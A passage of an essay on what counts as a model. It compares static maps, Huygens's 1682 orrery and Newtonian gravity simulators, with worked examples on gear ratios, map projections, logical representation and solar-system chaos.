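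Some answers that follow from the map are hard to work out. For instance, the 200 numbers determine the shortest round trip through all 100 towns, but there are about 5 × 10^155 possible round trips. Specialised programs can find the shortest one for this many towns, while a person with a ruler has little hope of doing so.

### The solar system, question by question

The printed map of the solar system in Andreas's lecture shows sizes in its upper half and distances in its lower half, with bars marking the range of each planet's distance from the Sun. The map is a good test because it is easy to see where each answer comes from. Some of the questions below are Andreas's own, and Mitchell suggests others in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*.

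| Question | What the reader does with the map |
|---|---|
| Which planet is nearest the Sun? | Finds the first mark in the lower half |
| Which planet is largest? | Compares the discs in the upper half |
| How many Earths would fit across Jupiter's red spot? | Measures two widths in the upper half and divides |
| How much farther from the Sun is Saturn than Mercury? | Measures two lengths in the lower half and subtracts |
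| Could Mercury run into Venus? | Checks whether their bars in the lower half overlap |
| How many Earths would fit side by side between the Earth and the Sun? | Uses the scales of both halves, then divides |
| If Mercury and the Earth line up at noon today, how will they stand at noon tomorrow? | Cannot answer from the map alone |
| What would happen if Jupiter and Mars changed places? | Cannot answer from the map |

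A reader can tell from a fixed picture that Mercury and Venus can't collide, even though collisions involve motion, because their distances from the Sun are never the same. Andreas imagines a misprinted map on which Mercury is drawn so large that it would sometimes run into Venus. A reader could catch that mistake without looking at the sky.

The question of how many Earths would fit between the Earth and the Sun shows why the map has two halves. On a single scale, with the Earth one millimetre wide, the Sun would be nearly 12 metres away and Neptune about 350. Andreas mentions a trail in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, where signs show the planets' sizes and distances on the same scale. A walker there can compare a size with a distance directly, but has to walk a long way to do so.

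The map doesn't show how the planets move, so a reader can use it to work out tomorrow's positions only if they already know a rule for that, such as Kepler's third law. The law says that if a planet's average distance from the Sun is d times the Earth's, its year is d^1.5 times ours. The map puts Mercury at about 0.39 of the Earth's distance, which gives a year of about 88 days, so Mercury gains roughly three degrees on the Earth each day.

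### The same facts, listed or drawn

A table of the 200 coordinates and a drawn map of the 100 towns contain the same facts. But to find the town nearest to a given one, a reader of the table has to calculate and compare 99 distances, while a reader of the map only has to look around the town's dot. In the terms of Larkin and Simon's *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* (1987), the table and the map are informationally equivalent, because a reader can infer everything in either one from the other. They are not computationally equivalent, which would also require that whatever a reader can infer easily and quickly from one is easy and quick to infer from the other.

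Larkin and Simon's first example is a problem about pulleys. A weight hangs from a rope that goes over pulley A and down to a second weight, which it partly supports. A second rope holds up pulley A, runs over pulley B, passes under pulley C and ends at the ceiling. Pulley C also supports the second weight. The task is to find how heavy the second weight must be for everything to balance. Everyone they watched try this made a sketch. If the first weight is 1, the first rope pulls with a force of 1 on each side of pulley A, so the rope holding pulley A carries 2. That rope pulls up with 2 on each side of pulley C, which makes 4, and the first rope adds 1 more, so the second weight is 5.

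Larkin and Simon wrote the problem as a list of formal statements. By their count, a simple program would have to examine 138 statements to take these steps, because at each step it had to search the list for the ones about the right rope. They then indexed the same facts by location, as a drawing does. The program could now find everything about one spot together and never had more than two neighbouring spots to try next, which eliminated almost all of the searching.

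In Larkin and Simon's second example, from geometry, the diagram helped mainly with recognising the relevant parts of the problem. Two lines cross a pair of parallel lines and cross each other in between, and one of them cuts the other's middle segment in half. The task is to prove that the two resulting triangles have the same shape and size. The problem statement doesn't identify the angles and sides that the proof needs. Their program began with 15 items and, before it could start on the geometry, had to add 78 more describing points, segments, angles and triangles that anyone who draws the figure can see. The geometry itself added only 10.

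Larkin and Simon got these counts by analyzing programs, not by timing people. They assume that the eye supplies the 78 facts with almost no effort, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The figure of 138 also depends on a crude search method, and they acknowledge that someone could add an index to the list.

They conclude that a diagram helps only a reader who knows how to use it. A strong chess player sees an open file, a clear line of squares running up the board, where a beginner sees separate empty squares. Physics teachers complain that students refuse to draw diagrams, but a student who doesn't know what to infer from a diagram gains little by drawing one. A computer without a camera can't use a printed map at all, so the table of coordinates is more useful to it.

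### Free rides, and what they cost

A map shows facts that its maker did not set out to draw. If the mapmaker draws a church 2 km north of the station and a mill 3 km north of the church, the map also shows that the mill is 5 km north of the station. Atsushi Shimojima, who studies how diagrams carry information, calls this a "free ride". Carter (2021), in *"Free rides" in Mathematics*, explains that some representations let a reader read off a further fact that follows from the facts put into them.

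Shimojima's *The Inferential-Expressive Trade-Off* analyses an even plainer example than a map, a table of printers. Each row stands for a type of printer, each column stands for a function, and a circle means that the printer has the function. Suppose printer A has only functions F1 and F3, B has only F3 and F4, and C has only F1, F3 and F6.

| Printer | F1 | F2 | F3 | F4 | F5 | F6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
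| A | ○ | | ○ | | | |
| B | | | ○ | ○ | | |
| C | ○ | | ○ | | | ○ |

The F2 column is empty, so none of the three printers has F2. The F3 column is full, so all of them have F3. The person who filled in the rows didn't have to think about either fact.

But this table cannot record only that exactly two of the printers have F1. The two circles in the F1 column have to go in particular rows, so they also show which two printers have it. Each of the other fifteen cells has to contain a circle or a blank, so anyone who fills in the table makes fifteen further claims without intending to.

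Shimojima traces the benefit and the drawback to the same cause, which is that each way of filling in the table matches exactly one complete description of which printers have which functions. The 18 cells can be filled in 2^18 = 262,144 ways. The facts about A, B and C together leave only one possible table, so whatever follows from those facts is visible in it. "Exactly two printers have F1" is true in 3 × 2^15 = 98,304 of the tables, so drawing any one of them adds information that the sentence doesn't contain. He thinks the same explanation holds for many geographical maps. It doesn't hold for all diagrams, though. He notes that Venn diagrams, which show sets as overlapping circles, offer many free rides but are much less rigid.

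The corresponding limit on maps is that the placement of symbols alone cannot express "or". Suppose a walker knows that a campsite is either by the lake or by the bridge. A single tent symbol by the lake would show more than the walker knows, and tents in both places would show two campsites. The walker can draw two maps, or join two tents with a dotted line and explain in the legend that only one of them is real. The dotted line works, but it gets the meaning "or" from the legend, not from the spacing of the symbols.

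### What "or" costs in logic

Logical formulas express "or" easily, so they are useful for seeing how "or" makes a representation harder to read. Knowledge compilation translates a set of logical statements in advance into a form that lets a program answer many questions quickly. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2011) compares more than a dozen forms by how compact they are and by which kinds of question they make quick to answer. "Quick" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the form's size.

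Suppose Ann, Ben or both must be at a front desk on each of ten days. The shortest way to record this rule is a list of ten conditions, starting with "Ann or Ben on day 1". We could instead list the minimal ways to satisfy the rule, each naming one person per day. There are 2^10 = 1,024 of these. We could also list every attendance pattern the rule allows. Each day has three possibilities (Ann alone, Ben alone or both), so this list has 3^10 = 59,049 entries and is in effect a lookup table.

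The manager now asks whether the rule can still hold if Ben is away on day 4. With the table of 59,049 patterns, a program searches for one without Ben on that day. With the ten conditions, it only has to check the one for day 4, because no two conditions have anything in common. Darwiche and Marquis call a form decomposable when the parts joined by "and" share no variables, and this property alone makes such questions quick to answer. The survey of towns is similarly easy to correct because each town has its own two numbers.

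The shortcut fails if the manager adds rules that link the days and the people in complicated ways, because meeting one condition may then break another. No known method quickly answers such questions for every list of conditions, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Compiling the list into another form can help, but not always. Darwiche and Marquis cite a classical result that, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false, some sets of statements have no reasonably small form from which a program could quickly tell whether a given "or" statement follows.

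Adding restrictions to a form often lets a program answer more kinds of question quickly, but it usually makes the form larger. An ordinary list of alternatives joined by "or", however, can be far longer than the best decomposable form without letting a program quickly answer any more of the kinds of question that Darwiche and Marquis study. The list of 1,024 does better because it contains every minimal alternative and nothing else. A program can quickly check whether two lists of this stricter kind express the same rule, for instance. Darwiche and Marquis advise designers to decide first which questions they need to answer, and then to choose the most compact form that allows quick answers to them. They add that people can't easily write or read the most powerful forms.

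### Are maps a different kind of thing from sentences?

Philosophers have argued about whether maps and sentences differ only in which questions they make easy to answer, or in some deeper way. In 1971 Aaron Sloman, a philosopher working on artificial intelligence, distinguished "analogical" representations, such as maps, from "Fregean" ones, such as sentences and formulas, named after the logician Gottlob Frege. In an analogical representation, relations between the parts stand for relations between the parts of the target. On a map of Paris, the patch that depicts the Louvre is part of the patch that depicts Paris, just as the Louvre is part of Paris. The Fregean phrase "the mayor of Paris" contains the word "Paris", but the mayor doesn't contain the city. Shimojima reports that Sloman suggested analogical systems gain problem-solving power by giving up generality.

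Elisabeth Camp argued in 2007 that maps are more like sentences than people suppose. They use symbols that recur and combine by rules, so someone who can read a map with a church to the north of a lake can also read one with the lake to the north of the church. Maps differ from sentences in that their rule of combination is spatial. Camp concluded that a creature could think in an orderly way with something like maps, without anything like a language in its head, but would have trouble with thoughts that aren't about any particular place, such as the thought that somebody somewhere owns a boat.

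In 2009 Michael Rescorla drew a sharper distinction between maps and sentences. In the sentence "The church is old", a predicate applies to a named thing, and he argued that nothing in a map works this way. Part of his evidence was how people read gaps. A guidebook that doesn't mention a church may have left it out, but if a map marks churches and shows none at a certain spot, readers conclude that there is no church there. The philosophers Roberto Casati and Achille Varzi had earlier proposed the opposite analysis, in which each region of a map is a subject and its colour or symbol is a predicate. A map is then close to a long string of simple sentences joined by "and".

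The exchange of generality for easy answers doesn't distinguish maps from logical formulas, because Darwiche and Marquis find the same exchange among formulas. Their table of permitted patterns is as much a formula as the ten conditions are. Camp and Rescorla may still be right that maps combine their symbols differently, which would matter a good deal to a theory of thought but less to whether something is a model in Andreas's sense. A program can compute all 4,950 distances from 100 sentences of the form "Town 17 is 3 km east and 4 km north of the corner" with about as much work as from coordinates in any other notation.

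### Stretched, coded and out of date

A ruler gives nearly correct distances on a map of a region small enough to treat as flat, but it can't on a map of the whole Earth. A route from the North Pole straight down to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and straight back to the Pole forms a triangle with three right angles. The angles of a flat triangle add up to only two right angles. No flat map can therefore keep every distance in proportion, so a mapmaker has to choose what to distort.

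At 60 degrees north, a circle of latitude is half as long as the equator. A rectangular world map draws both at the same width, so it stretches everything at 60 degrees to twice its proper width. To keep angles correct, the mapmaker must also double the height, which makes areas four times their proper size. Gerardus Mercator's 1569 projection does this. It lets a sailor plot a constant compass course as a straight line, but it makes Greenland look about as large as Africa, which is about 14 times larger. To keep areas correct instead, the mapmaker must halve the height, which turns a square field at that latitude into a strip four times as wide as it is high. No flat map can keep all angles and all areas correct, because it would then also keep all short distances correct, which the Earth's curvature makes impossible.

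These distortions come from drawing a round Earth on a flat sheet. A program that has each city's latitude and longitude, and the formula for distances on a sphere, can calculate distances, directions and areas correctly from a single record, while a person with a ruler needs one map for navigation and another for comparing the sizes of countries.

The reader also has to know which features of a map are meant to carry information. The London Underground map that Harry Beck designed in the early 1930s accurately shows the order of the stations and the connections between lines, so passengers can use it to count stops. They can't use it to measure distances, because it isn't drawn to scale.

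Finally, a map doesn't change when the thing it represents does. If the council builds a bypass, an old road map won't show it, and the reader can't tell from the map that it's missing. How soon a map goes out of date depends on what it records. A map of the planets' distances from the Sun will stay useful for centuries, but a chart of their positions tonight will give the wrong position for Mercury within days.

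### Too little to count?

Some people require more of a model than this. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Mitchell describes the mental models behind human understanding as compressed, causal in structure, and able to run as simulations and yield predictions. The solar-system map is compressed, but it doesn't represent causes and can't be run as a simulation. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives the example of Alan Turing's chess program. The program was built around a model of the game that it updated after every move, so a printed picture of the board before the first move would not have been enough.

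Andreas calls the map "maybe the simplest kind of model", but grants that people are a little more willing to call an orrery a model. In *muddles about models*, Marcus criticises a claim that a language model contains geography. He objects that correlations between cities and what people write about them are no substitute for a map, so he too treats a map as worth having.

Maps can also partly meet the demand for prediction. A walker with a map can predict that the path to the left will reach the river in 2 km, and can compare routes without walking them. These predictions work because the terrain stays still while the walker moves. A road map also supports some counterfactual questions. A driver who wants to know how to get home if the old bridge were closed can cross it out and look for another route, and the rest of the map remains correct because the other roads don't depend on the bridge.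 The same method would fail if someone crossed out Jupiter and redrew it where Mars was on a chart of the planets' paths, because the planets pull on one another and their later paths would change. It would also fail for roads if the driver asked how traffic would shift once the bridge had closed.

A map meets both conditions in Andreas's account, so by that account it is a model, and it is often the best one for questions about fixed features. The stricter definitions suit someone who wants to know what will happen next. That person needs a rule for change, which either the reader supplies, as with Kepler's law, or a craftsman builds into the device.

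## An orrery: motion built into gears

The maker of an orrery builds the rule for how the planets move into its gears. The name dates from about 1712, when the London instrument maker John Rowley made one for Charles Boyle, the fourth Earl of Orrery, but craftsmen had been building such machines since antiquity. One crank moves all the planets, each at its own pace. The maker sets these paces by choosing how many teeth each gear has.

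### From teeth to periods

When two gears mesh, the same number of teeth pass on each. If a gear with 10 teeth drives one with 40, each turn of the small gear moves the large one by 10 teeth, or a quarter of a turn. A planet attached to the large gear goes round once for every four turns of the small one. If the maker fixes several driving gears to one axle and meshes each with a different planet's gear, each planet gets its own period.

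The Dutch astronomer Christiaan Huygens designed such a machine for the French Academy of Sciences, and the clockmaker Johannes van Ceulen had finished it by August 1682. According to Huygens's account, in *Oeuvres complètes. Tome XXI. Cosmologie* (1944), it is a wooden octagon two feet across that hangs on a wall. Half-globes for the six planets then known travel along slots in a gilded copper plate. Behind the plate, a clock turns an iron axle once a year, and the axle carries a driving wheel for each planet. To see the planets on another date, the user fits a crank to the side. Each turn moves all the planets forward or back by a year, and two small windows show the day and the year. The machine covers dates from 100 years in the past to 200 in the future.

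Earth's two wheels have equal numbers of teeth, so Earth goes round once per turn of the axle. Mercury was harder, and *The application of continued fractions in Christiaan Huygens' planetarium* (Van den Bosch, 2018) describes how Huygens chained four wheels together for it. A 121-tooth wheel drives a 12-tooth wheel, and a 7-tooth wheel that turns with the 12-tooth wheel drives a 17-tooth wheel. The ratios multiply, so Mercury goes round 121/12 × 7/17 = 847/204 times, or about 4.152, for each turn of the axle. A single pair of wheels with the same ratio would have needed 847 and 204 teeth.

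The Moon's wheels ride on the ring that carries the Earth. As this ring turns, a 12-tooth wheel rolls along the inside of a second, fixed ring with 137 teeth. A 13-tooth wheel on the same spindle drives another 12-tooth wheel, which carries the Moon. This gives 137/12 × 13/12 = 12.3681 lunar months a year, compared with the true number of 12.3683.

### Saturn's 206 teeth

Huygens took the planets' speeds from tables by the Italian astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli. In 365 days, Saturn moves 12 degrees, 13 minutes, 34 seconds and 18 thirds, where a third is a sixtieth of a second of arc. The Earth moves 359 degrees, 45 minutes, 40 seconds and 31 thirds. In thirds, the two angles are 2,640,858 and 77,708,431. Dividing the second number by the first gives Saturn's period in years, about 29.42545. Wheels with those numbers of teeth would give exactly that ratio, but nobody could make them.

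To find smaller numbers, Huygens divided the larger by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, then that remainder by the next one, and so on:

77,708,431 = 29 × 2,640,858 + 1,123,549

2,640,858 = 2 × 1,123,549 + 393,760

1,123,549 = 2 × 393,760 + 336,029

393,760 = 1 × 336,029 + 57,731

336,029 = 5 × 57,731 + 47,374

The multipliers 29, 2, 2, 1, 5 and so on form what mathematicians call a continued fraction:

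77,708,431 / 2,640,858 = 29 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + 1/(1 + 1/(5 + …))))

Cutting the continued fraction off early gives simpler fractions that approximate the full value. Stopping after the first 2 gives 29 + 1/2 = 59/2. Stopping after the 1 gives 29 + 1/(2 + 1/3) = 29 + 3/7 = 206/7, and stopping after the 5 gives 1,177/40. Huygens argued that no fraction with smaller numbers comes closer to the target than one obtained this way, and van den Bosch gives a modern proof for the standard definition of "closest". Huygens also noticed that stopping just before a large multiplier gives a good approximation, because the part left off is small. For π, the multipliers begin 3, 7, 15, 1, 292, and stopping before the 292 gives 355/113, which is correct to six decimal places.

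For Saturn he stopped before the 5, giving its wheel 206 teeth and the driving wheel 7. Van den Bosch reports that an earlier version of the design had used 59/2, with wheels of 118 and 4 teeth.

### The drift after a century

By Huygens's figures, Saturn completes 100/29.42545 = 3.398419 orbits in a hundred years. The machine's Saturn completes 100 × 7/206 = 3.398058, so it falls behind by 0.000361 of an orbit, which is 0.13 degrees or 7.8 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). This agrees with Huygens's statement that Saturn needs moving forward by 1 minute 34 seconds of arc every 20 years, or 7 minutes 50 seconds per century.

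Van den Bosch finds the same gap between the two ratios, 0.00312, but describes it as 0.3123 per cent of a rotation. The ratios are in Earth years, so the machine's Saturn takes 0.00312 years, or about 27 hours, too long to complete each orbit. That is only about 0.011 per cent of an orbit, which lasts more than 29 years.

Astronomers measure a planet's year in two ways, so the machine's periods have to be compared with modern values measured the same way. For the 1682 machine, Huygens timed the outer planets' return to the same point of the ecliptic, the circle that the Sun appears to follow through the sky, counting from the spring equinox. The equinox moves backwards round this circle about once in 26,000 years, so Saturn returns to the same position relative to the equinox in about 29.424 years, sooner than it returns to the same stars, which takes about 29.457. Someone who used the second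 value would conclude that the machine's Saturn runs 1.2 degrees fast per century, when it actually runs slow.

| Saturn's wheel and its driver | Error after 100 years, by Huygens's figures | Error after 100 years, by the modern period |
|---|---|---|
| 59 to 2 (as 118 and 4 teeth) | 3.09 degrees behind | 3.15 degrees behind |
| 206 to 7 | 7.8 arcminutes behind | 11.0 arcminutes behind |
| 1,177 to 40 | 1.1 arcminutes ahead | 2.1 arcminutes behind |

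With the wheels Huygens chose, the gears account for 7.8 of the 11.0 arcminutes of error and Riccioli's data for the other 3.2. With 1,177 teeth, the data would have become the larger source of error, so even finer gearing would have improved the accuracy little. Even the 11-arcminute error would be hard to see, because Saturn's orbit on the plate has a radius of about nine and a half inches, which puts the half-globe less than a millimetre out of place after a century.

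### A Greek predecessor

Andreas attributed the orrery to a Renaissance goldsmith, but Greek craftsmen were building planetary gearing about two thousand years ago. The Antikythera mechanism was found in an ancient shipwreck in 1901. About a third of it survives, in 82 corroded fragments that contain 30 gears. Freeth, Higgon and colleagues (2021) reconstructed its display of the planets in *A Model of the Cosmos in the ancient Greek Antikythera Mechanism*, partly from inscriptions that X-ray scans had revealed inside the fragments.

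The maker had the same trouble with large numbers as Huygens. Babylonian astronomers knew that Venus goes through roughly 5 cycles relative to the Sun in 8 years or, much more accurately, 720 cycles in 1,151 years. But 1,151 is prime, so the maker could not have split it between smaller wheels and would have needed one with 1,151 teeth. The inscriptions contain the number 462 for Venus, which researchers interpret as 289 cycles in 462 years. That gives 1.59862 years per cycle, compared with 1.59861 from the 1,151-year figure, and is far easier to build because both numbers split into small factors (289 = 17 × 17 and 462 = 2 × 3 × 7 × 11). For Saturn the relation is 427 cycles in 442 years. Saturn goes round 442 − 427 = 15 times in that period, or once every 29.47 years.

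The planetary gears are lost. The inscriptions are good evidence for the periods of Venus and Saturn, but Freeth and colleagues had to infer those of Mercury, Mars and Jupiter by assuming that the designer wanted accurate periods, small factors and wheels that several planets could share. *Eclipse Prediction on the Ancient Greek Astronomical Calculating Machine* (Freeth, 2014) describes a better-documented part of the machine, a spiral dial on the back that covers a cycle of 223 lunar months, about 18 years, and has symbols giving the type and time of each eclipse. These symbols are stored answers, and the gears only bring the pointer to the right one, although the same list is reused every cycle.

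### Where on a date, and when next

Hartmann's *The World as a Process* (1996) also separates static models from dynamic ones, which include assumptions about how a system changes over time. It defines a simulation as the imitation of one process by another, where a process is an object or system whose state changes over time. Cranking an orrery fits this definition because the turning wheels imitate the moving planets. Hartmann calls the imitation of one physical process by another an "experimental simulation", but concentrates on simulations that solve a model's equations, usually on a computer. A cranked orrery is not a simulator in the stricter sense, because its user cannot change the conditions that govern the motion.

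A reader can use a dynamic model of the planets to find where they will be on a given date, or when they will be in a given arrangement.

A user of Huygens's machine finds where Mars will be in 50 years by turning the crank 50 times, until the right date appears in the windows. They find where Mars will appear in the sky by stretching a thread from the Earth to Mars and a parallel thread from the Sun to the scale of degrees around the edge. Someone using a formula instead divides the elapsed time by Mars's period, discards the whole orbits and adds the remaining fraction of an orbit to the starting position. This calculation takes the same effort for 5,000 years as for 50, while the machine needs another turn of the crank for each additional year.

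An orrery can also be used to find out when something will happen. Suppose the Earth has just passed directly between the Sun and Mars, and someone wants to know when this will happen again. They turn the crank until the Earth is back between the other two, without needing to know beforehand how many turns it will take.

Using the formula takes a little more thought. The Earth orbits the Sun in 365.26 days and Mars in 686.98, so each day the Earth gains 360/365.26 − 360/686.98 = 0.4616 degrees on Mars. To catch up with Mars again, it has to gain 360 degrees, which takes 360/0.4616, or about 780 days. If Mars started 90 degrees ahead, the wait would be 90/0.4616 = 195 days. The machine's gear teeth also give the 780-day interval. Huygens calculated a ratio of 79 to 42 for Mars's wheels, so Mars makes 42 orbits in 79 years. The Earth therefore overtakes Mars 79 − 42 = 37 times in that period,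 or once every 79/37 = 2.135 years, which is about 780 days and a little over two turns of the crank.

But 780 days is an average. The Earth overtook Mars in July 2018 and again about 810 days later, in October 2020. After January 2025, the wait is only about 765 days. The intervals vary because planets move faster when they are nearer the Sun, an effect that is especially strong for Mars. To calculate the date of an overtaking, a reader has to work out both planets' positions on a trial date, compare them, adjust the date and repeat. Huygens shaped the gear teeth to reproduce the uneven speeds, so his machine shows the varying intervals without any extra work by the user.

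The crank has another advantage when the arrangement is complicated. Anyone can turn it and watch for the next time the Earth, Mars and Jupiter lie within five degrees of a single line from the Sun, even though few people could write down a formula for when that will happen.

### What the brass keeps fixed

Huygens compared his machine to a perpetual ephemeris. An ephemeris is a printed table of planetary positions, and one that listed each planet's position for every day of the machine's 300-year range would have 6 × 365 × 300 = 657,000 entries. The machine replaces this table with fewer than fifty numbers. For each planet, they give the number of teeth on its wheels, the size, offset and direction of its slot, and its starting position.

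Those numbers are facts about one particular solar system, and the maker had to supply them all. The slots and wheels fit Kepler's third law only because Huygens took both from astronomical tables. If van Ceulen had cut 118 teeth on Saturn's wheel and 8 on its driver, Saturn would have gone round the same slot in under 15 years, and the machine would have run just as smoothly.

The maker also decides what to leave out. Huygens's Jupiter carries four moons and his Saturn five, but they are fixed in place, because the machine was too small and gearing them would have taken too much work. He also could not show the planets on the same scale as their orbits, because they would have been too small to see. Instead, he had the relative sizes of the Sun and planets engraved on an empty part of the plate, so the face of this orrery includes a small static model, much like the upper half of Andreas's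 map.

Nothing in the machine represents gravity. Van Ceulen finished it five years before Isaac Newton published his law, and the brass planets are connected only by the axle that drives them all. A screw holds each driving wheel to the axle. If someone loosened the wheel for Mars and removed the planet, the others would move exactly as before. The real planets would also move almost as before for a few years, because Mars has only about a tenth of the Earth's mass. But the brass planets would move the same way even if someone removed Jupiter or filed the Sun off the plate, so the machine can't be used to predict how the real planets would move if one of these bodies were missing.

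Leaving out gravity also makes the orrery's ordinary predictions less accurate. Jupiter and Saturn pull on each other in a pattern that repeats roughly every 900 years, which moves Saturn as much as 0.8 degrees ahead of or behind its average position. That is more than four times the drift that Saturn's wheels and Riccioli's data together produce in a century. Better numbers of teeth would not remove this error, because the wheels repeat the same motion on every orbit.

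### Prediction without causes

Under Minsky's definition, something that predicts correctly but leaves out the causes is still a model. Huygens's machine reproduces the uneven speeds that Kepler had worked out, yet in his notes Huygens calls Kepler's idea that the Sun moves the planets a "false conclusion". A follower of Newton could have used the same machine while disagreeing with both of them about the causes. The Antikythera mechanism was further from the truth, since its makers put the Earth at the centre, but it could still give useful predictions of where the planets would appear in the sky.

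The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held a similar view about theories. In a passage Hartmann quotes, Carnap says that a physicist who can use a symbol of quantum mechanics to derive testable predictions has the only kind of understanding essential in science, even if he cannot translate the symbol into everyday language. Hartmann says he means more than this by "understanding", though he admits the word is notoriously hard to explain.

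People who want a model to represent causes can appeal to the physicist Heinrich Hertz, whom Hartmann also quotes. Hertz wrote in 1894 that we form internal images of things and develop from them, "as if from models", consequences that would appear only after a long time or as a result of our own intervention. An orrery can show where the planets will be after a long time, but not what would happen if we intervened. Mitchell's demand for causal structure and Weisberg's standard for a model's inner workings also support requiring a model to represent causes. An orrery misrepresents them. Its planets keep pace because they share an axle, so if the axle jams they all stop at once, and nothing in the solar system corresponds to that.

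Still, it would be odd to refuse to call an orrery a model because it leaves out causes. Printed maps leave them out too, and someone who only wants the date of the next alignment doesn't need them. But the machine gives its user no way to tell when it will stop being reliable. The user has to know about gravity to see that a star passing close to the Sun would ruin the orrery's predictions and that a comet crossing Saturn's orbit would not.

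## A simulator: computed gravity and a concrete bay

A gravity simulator computes the planets' orbits, rather than storing them, by repeatedly applying a rule for how bodies pull on one another. Unlike the user of an orrery, someone with a simulator can therefore make the Sun heavier or remove a planet and run the program again.

### One short step, repeated

The program starts from a list that gives each body's mass, its position (three numbers) and its velocity (three more). For the Sun and eight planets, that makes 9 × 7 = 63 numbers. Newton's law gives the pull between two bodies of masses m₁ and m₂ a distance d apart, where G is a constant of nature:

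F = G m₁ m₂ / d²

The program calculates the gravitational pull between every pair of bodies. For each body, it adds up the pulls, taking account of their directions, and divides the total by the body's mass to find how quickly its velocity is changing. It then moves every body a short way, updates the velocities, and repeats the calculation from the new positions and velocities.

Suppose the Earth is on a circle 149.6 million km from the Sun, moving at 29.78 km per second, and the program calculates its motion in one-day steps. In a day, the Sun's pull gives the Earth an inward speed of about 0.51 km per second. If the program applies that inward speed for the whole day, the Earth moves 2.57 million km along its path and 44,000 km towards the Sun. The real Earth gains its inward speed gradually, so it falls only about 22,000 km, just enough to keep it on the circle. Programs commonly correct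 this error by using the velocity halfway through the step.

Cassese, Rice and Lu (2025), in *A High-Precision, Differentiable Code for Solar System Ephemerides*, describe jorbit, a program that, for greater precision, calculates the gravitational pulls at seven points within each step and repeats the calculation until the result settles. They wanted errors below one part in ten billion because the Gaia spacecraft measures asteroid positions so finely.

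The fastest body determines how short the steps must be. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) reports that, with a conventional method, steps of 40 days are enough to follow Jupiter, but a simulation that includes Mercury needs steps of half a day.

N bodies form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so a simulator of the Sun and eight planets has 36 pulls to calculate per step, or about 26,000 for a year of half-day steps. A laptop does this in a fraction of a second. Doubling the number of bodies roughly quadruples the work, and the 1.4 million known asteroids would form about a trillion pairs. Jorbit avoids most of these calculations by treating small asteroids as if they had no mass. Each one then responds only to 27 larger bodies, which leaves about 39 million pulls to calculate per step.

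### A Sun five per cent heavier

We can answer some counterfactual questions without a program. Suppose the Sun's mass, M, suddenly rises by 5 per cent while the Earth is moving on a circle of radius r. Before the change, the Earth's speed v satisfies v² = GM/r. Just afterwards, the Earth's speed and distance from the Sun are the same, but the Sun's pull is now too strong for a circular orbit at that speed, so the Earth curves inward onto an ellipse.

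The Earth's energy just after the change determines the size of that ellipse. If a is the new mean distance (half the ellipse's long axis), then for each kilogram of the Earth:

v²/2 − 1.05GM/r = −1.05GM/(2a)

Replacing v² with GM/r and dividing through by GM gives:

0.5/r − 1.05/r = −0.525/a

So a = (0.525/0.55) r = 0.9545r, and the Earth's mean distance shrinks to about 0.955 of its old value.

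The Earth starts to fall inward at the moment of the change, so it is then at its farthest from the Sun. The farthest distance on an ellipse is a(1 + e), where e, the eccentricity, is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 for a very elongated ellipse. So 1 + e = r/a = 1.048, and e is about 0.048. At its nearest, the Earth would be at a(1 − e), or about 0.909 of its old distance.

The length of the year is proportional to √(a³/M), so the new year would last 365.25 × √(0.9545³/1.05), or about 332 days.

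That calculation depended on the words "suddenly" and "while the Earth is moving on a circle". Someone who simply asked "What if the Sun were 5 per cent heavier?" might have meant something else, and would then get a different answer:

| What the question means | The Earth's orbit | Length of the year |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun gains the mass suddenly | An ellipse with a mean distance of 0.955 | 332 days |
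| The Sun gains the mass over millions of years | A circle at 0.952 of the old distance | 331 days |
| The Sun was always heavier, and the Earth circles it at today's distance | A circle at the old distance | 356 days |

### Swapping Jupiter and Mars

The formulas above work because they involve only two bodies. In the 1890s, Henri Poincaré showed that no formulas of this kind can describe the motion of three bodies that all attract one another for all time.

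This matters for Andreas's question of what would happen if Jupiter and Mars swapped places. As a first guess, each planet would follow the other's old orbit, since the Sun's gravity accelerates heavy and light bodies equally. But Jupiter would pass within 0.524 Earth–Sun distances of the Earth, compared with 4.20 today, and its pull at the closest point would be (4.20/0.524)² = 64 times as strong. Whether those pulls cancel out or build up depends on where the planets are each time they pass, so their motion has to be calculated step by step.

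The person asking must also decide whether the planets exchange velocities as well as places. Jupiter moves at about 13 km per second, but a circular orbit at Mars's distance requires 24. If Jupiter kept its own velocity, it would fall to about 0.26 Earth–Sun distances from the Sun, inside the orbit of Mercury. If Mars kept its own 24 km per second, it would leave the solar system, because the escape speed at Jupiter's distance is about 18.5. In English, "swap them" doesn't distinguish these cases, but the program can't start without a position and a velocity for each planet. Andreas counts a harder language for asking questions among the disadvantages of a simulator, and having to specify such details is a large part of that difficulty.

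A heavier Sun would also shine more brightly, which would probably matter more to people on Earth than a shorter year. But a program that contains only masses and motions can't calculate how much brighter the Sun would be.

### What 2,501 runs can answer

Small errors in the starting positions also limit how far ahead a simulator is useful. Laskar found in 1989 that the inner solar system is chaotic, meaning that such errors grow exponentially, in this case about tenfold every 10 million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's starting position becomes about 150 metres after 10 million years and about 150 million km, roughly the distance to the Sun, after 100 million years.

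Measuring ten thousand times more precisely, which would reduce the 15-metre error to 1.5 millimetres, would delay the breakdown by only 40 million years. Laskar concludes that beyond about 100 million years, a single run shows only one possible future.

He and Mickaël Gastineau therefore asked how often different futures occur. In 2009 they reported 2,501 simulations of the next 5 billion years, roughly the time left before the Sun becomes a red giant. The simulations started from slightly different conditions, all consistent with astronomers' measurements. According to IMCCE's *Mercury, Mars, Venus and the Earth* (2009), a summary from Laskar's institute, each run took nearly four months, and the study used 7 million hours of computing time.

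In about 1 per cent of the runs, Mercury's orbit became very elongated, but not all of these runs ended in a collision. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) counts nine collisions between Mercury and Venus, six between Mercury and the Sun, and one between Mars and the Sun. That is 16 collisions in 2,501 runs, or 0.64 per cent, with a 98 per cent confidence interval from 0.36 to 1.13 per cent. In a separate set of 10,560 runs, the same paper finds 42 collisions, or 0.40 per cent.

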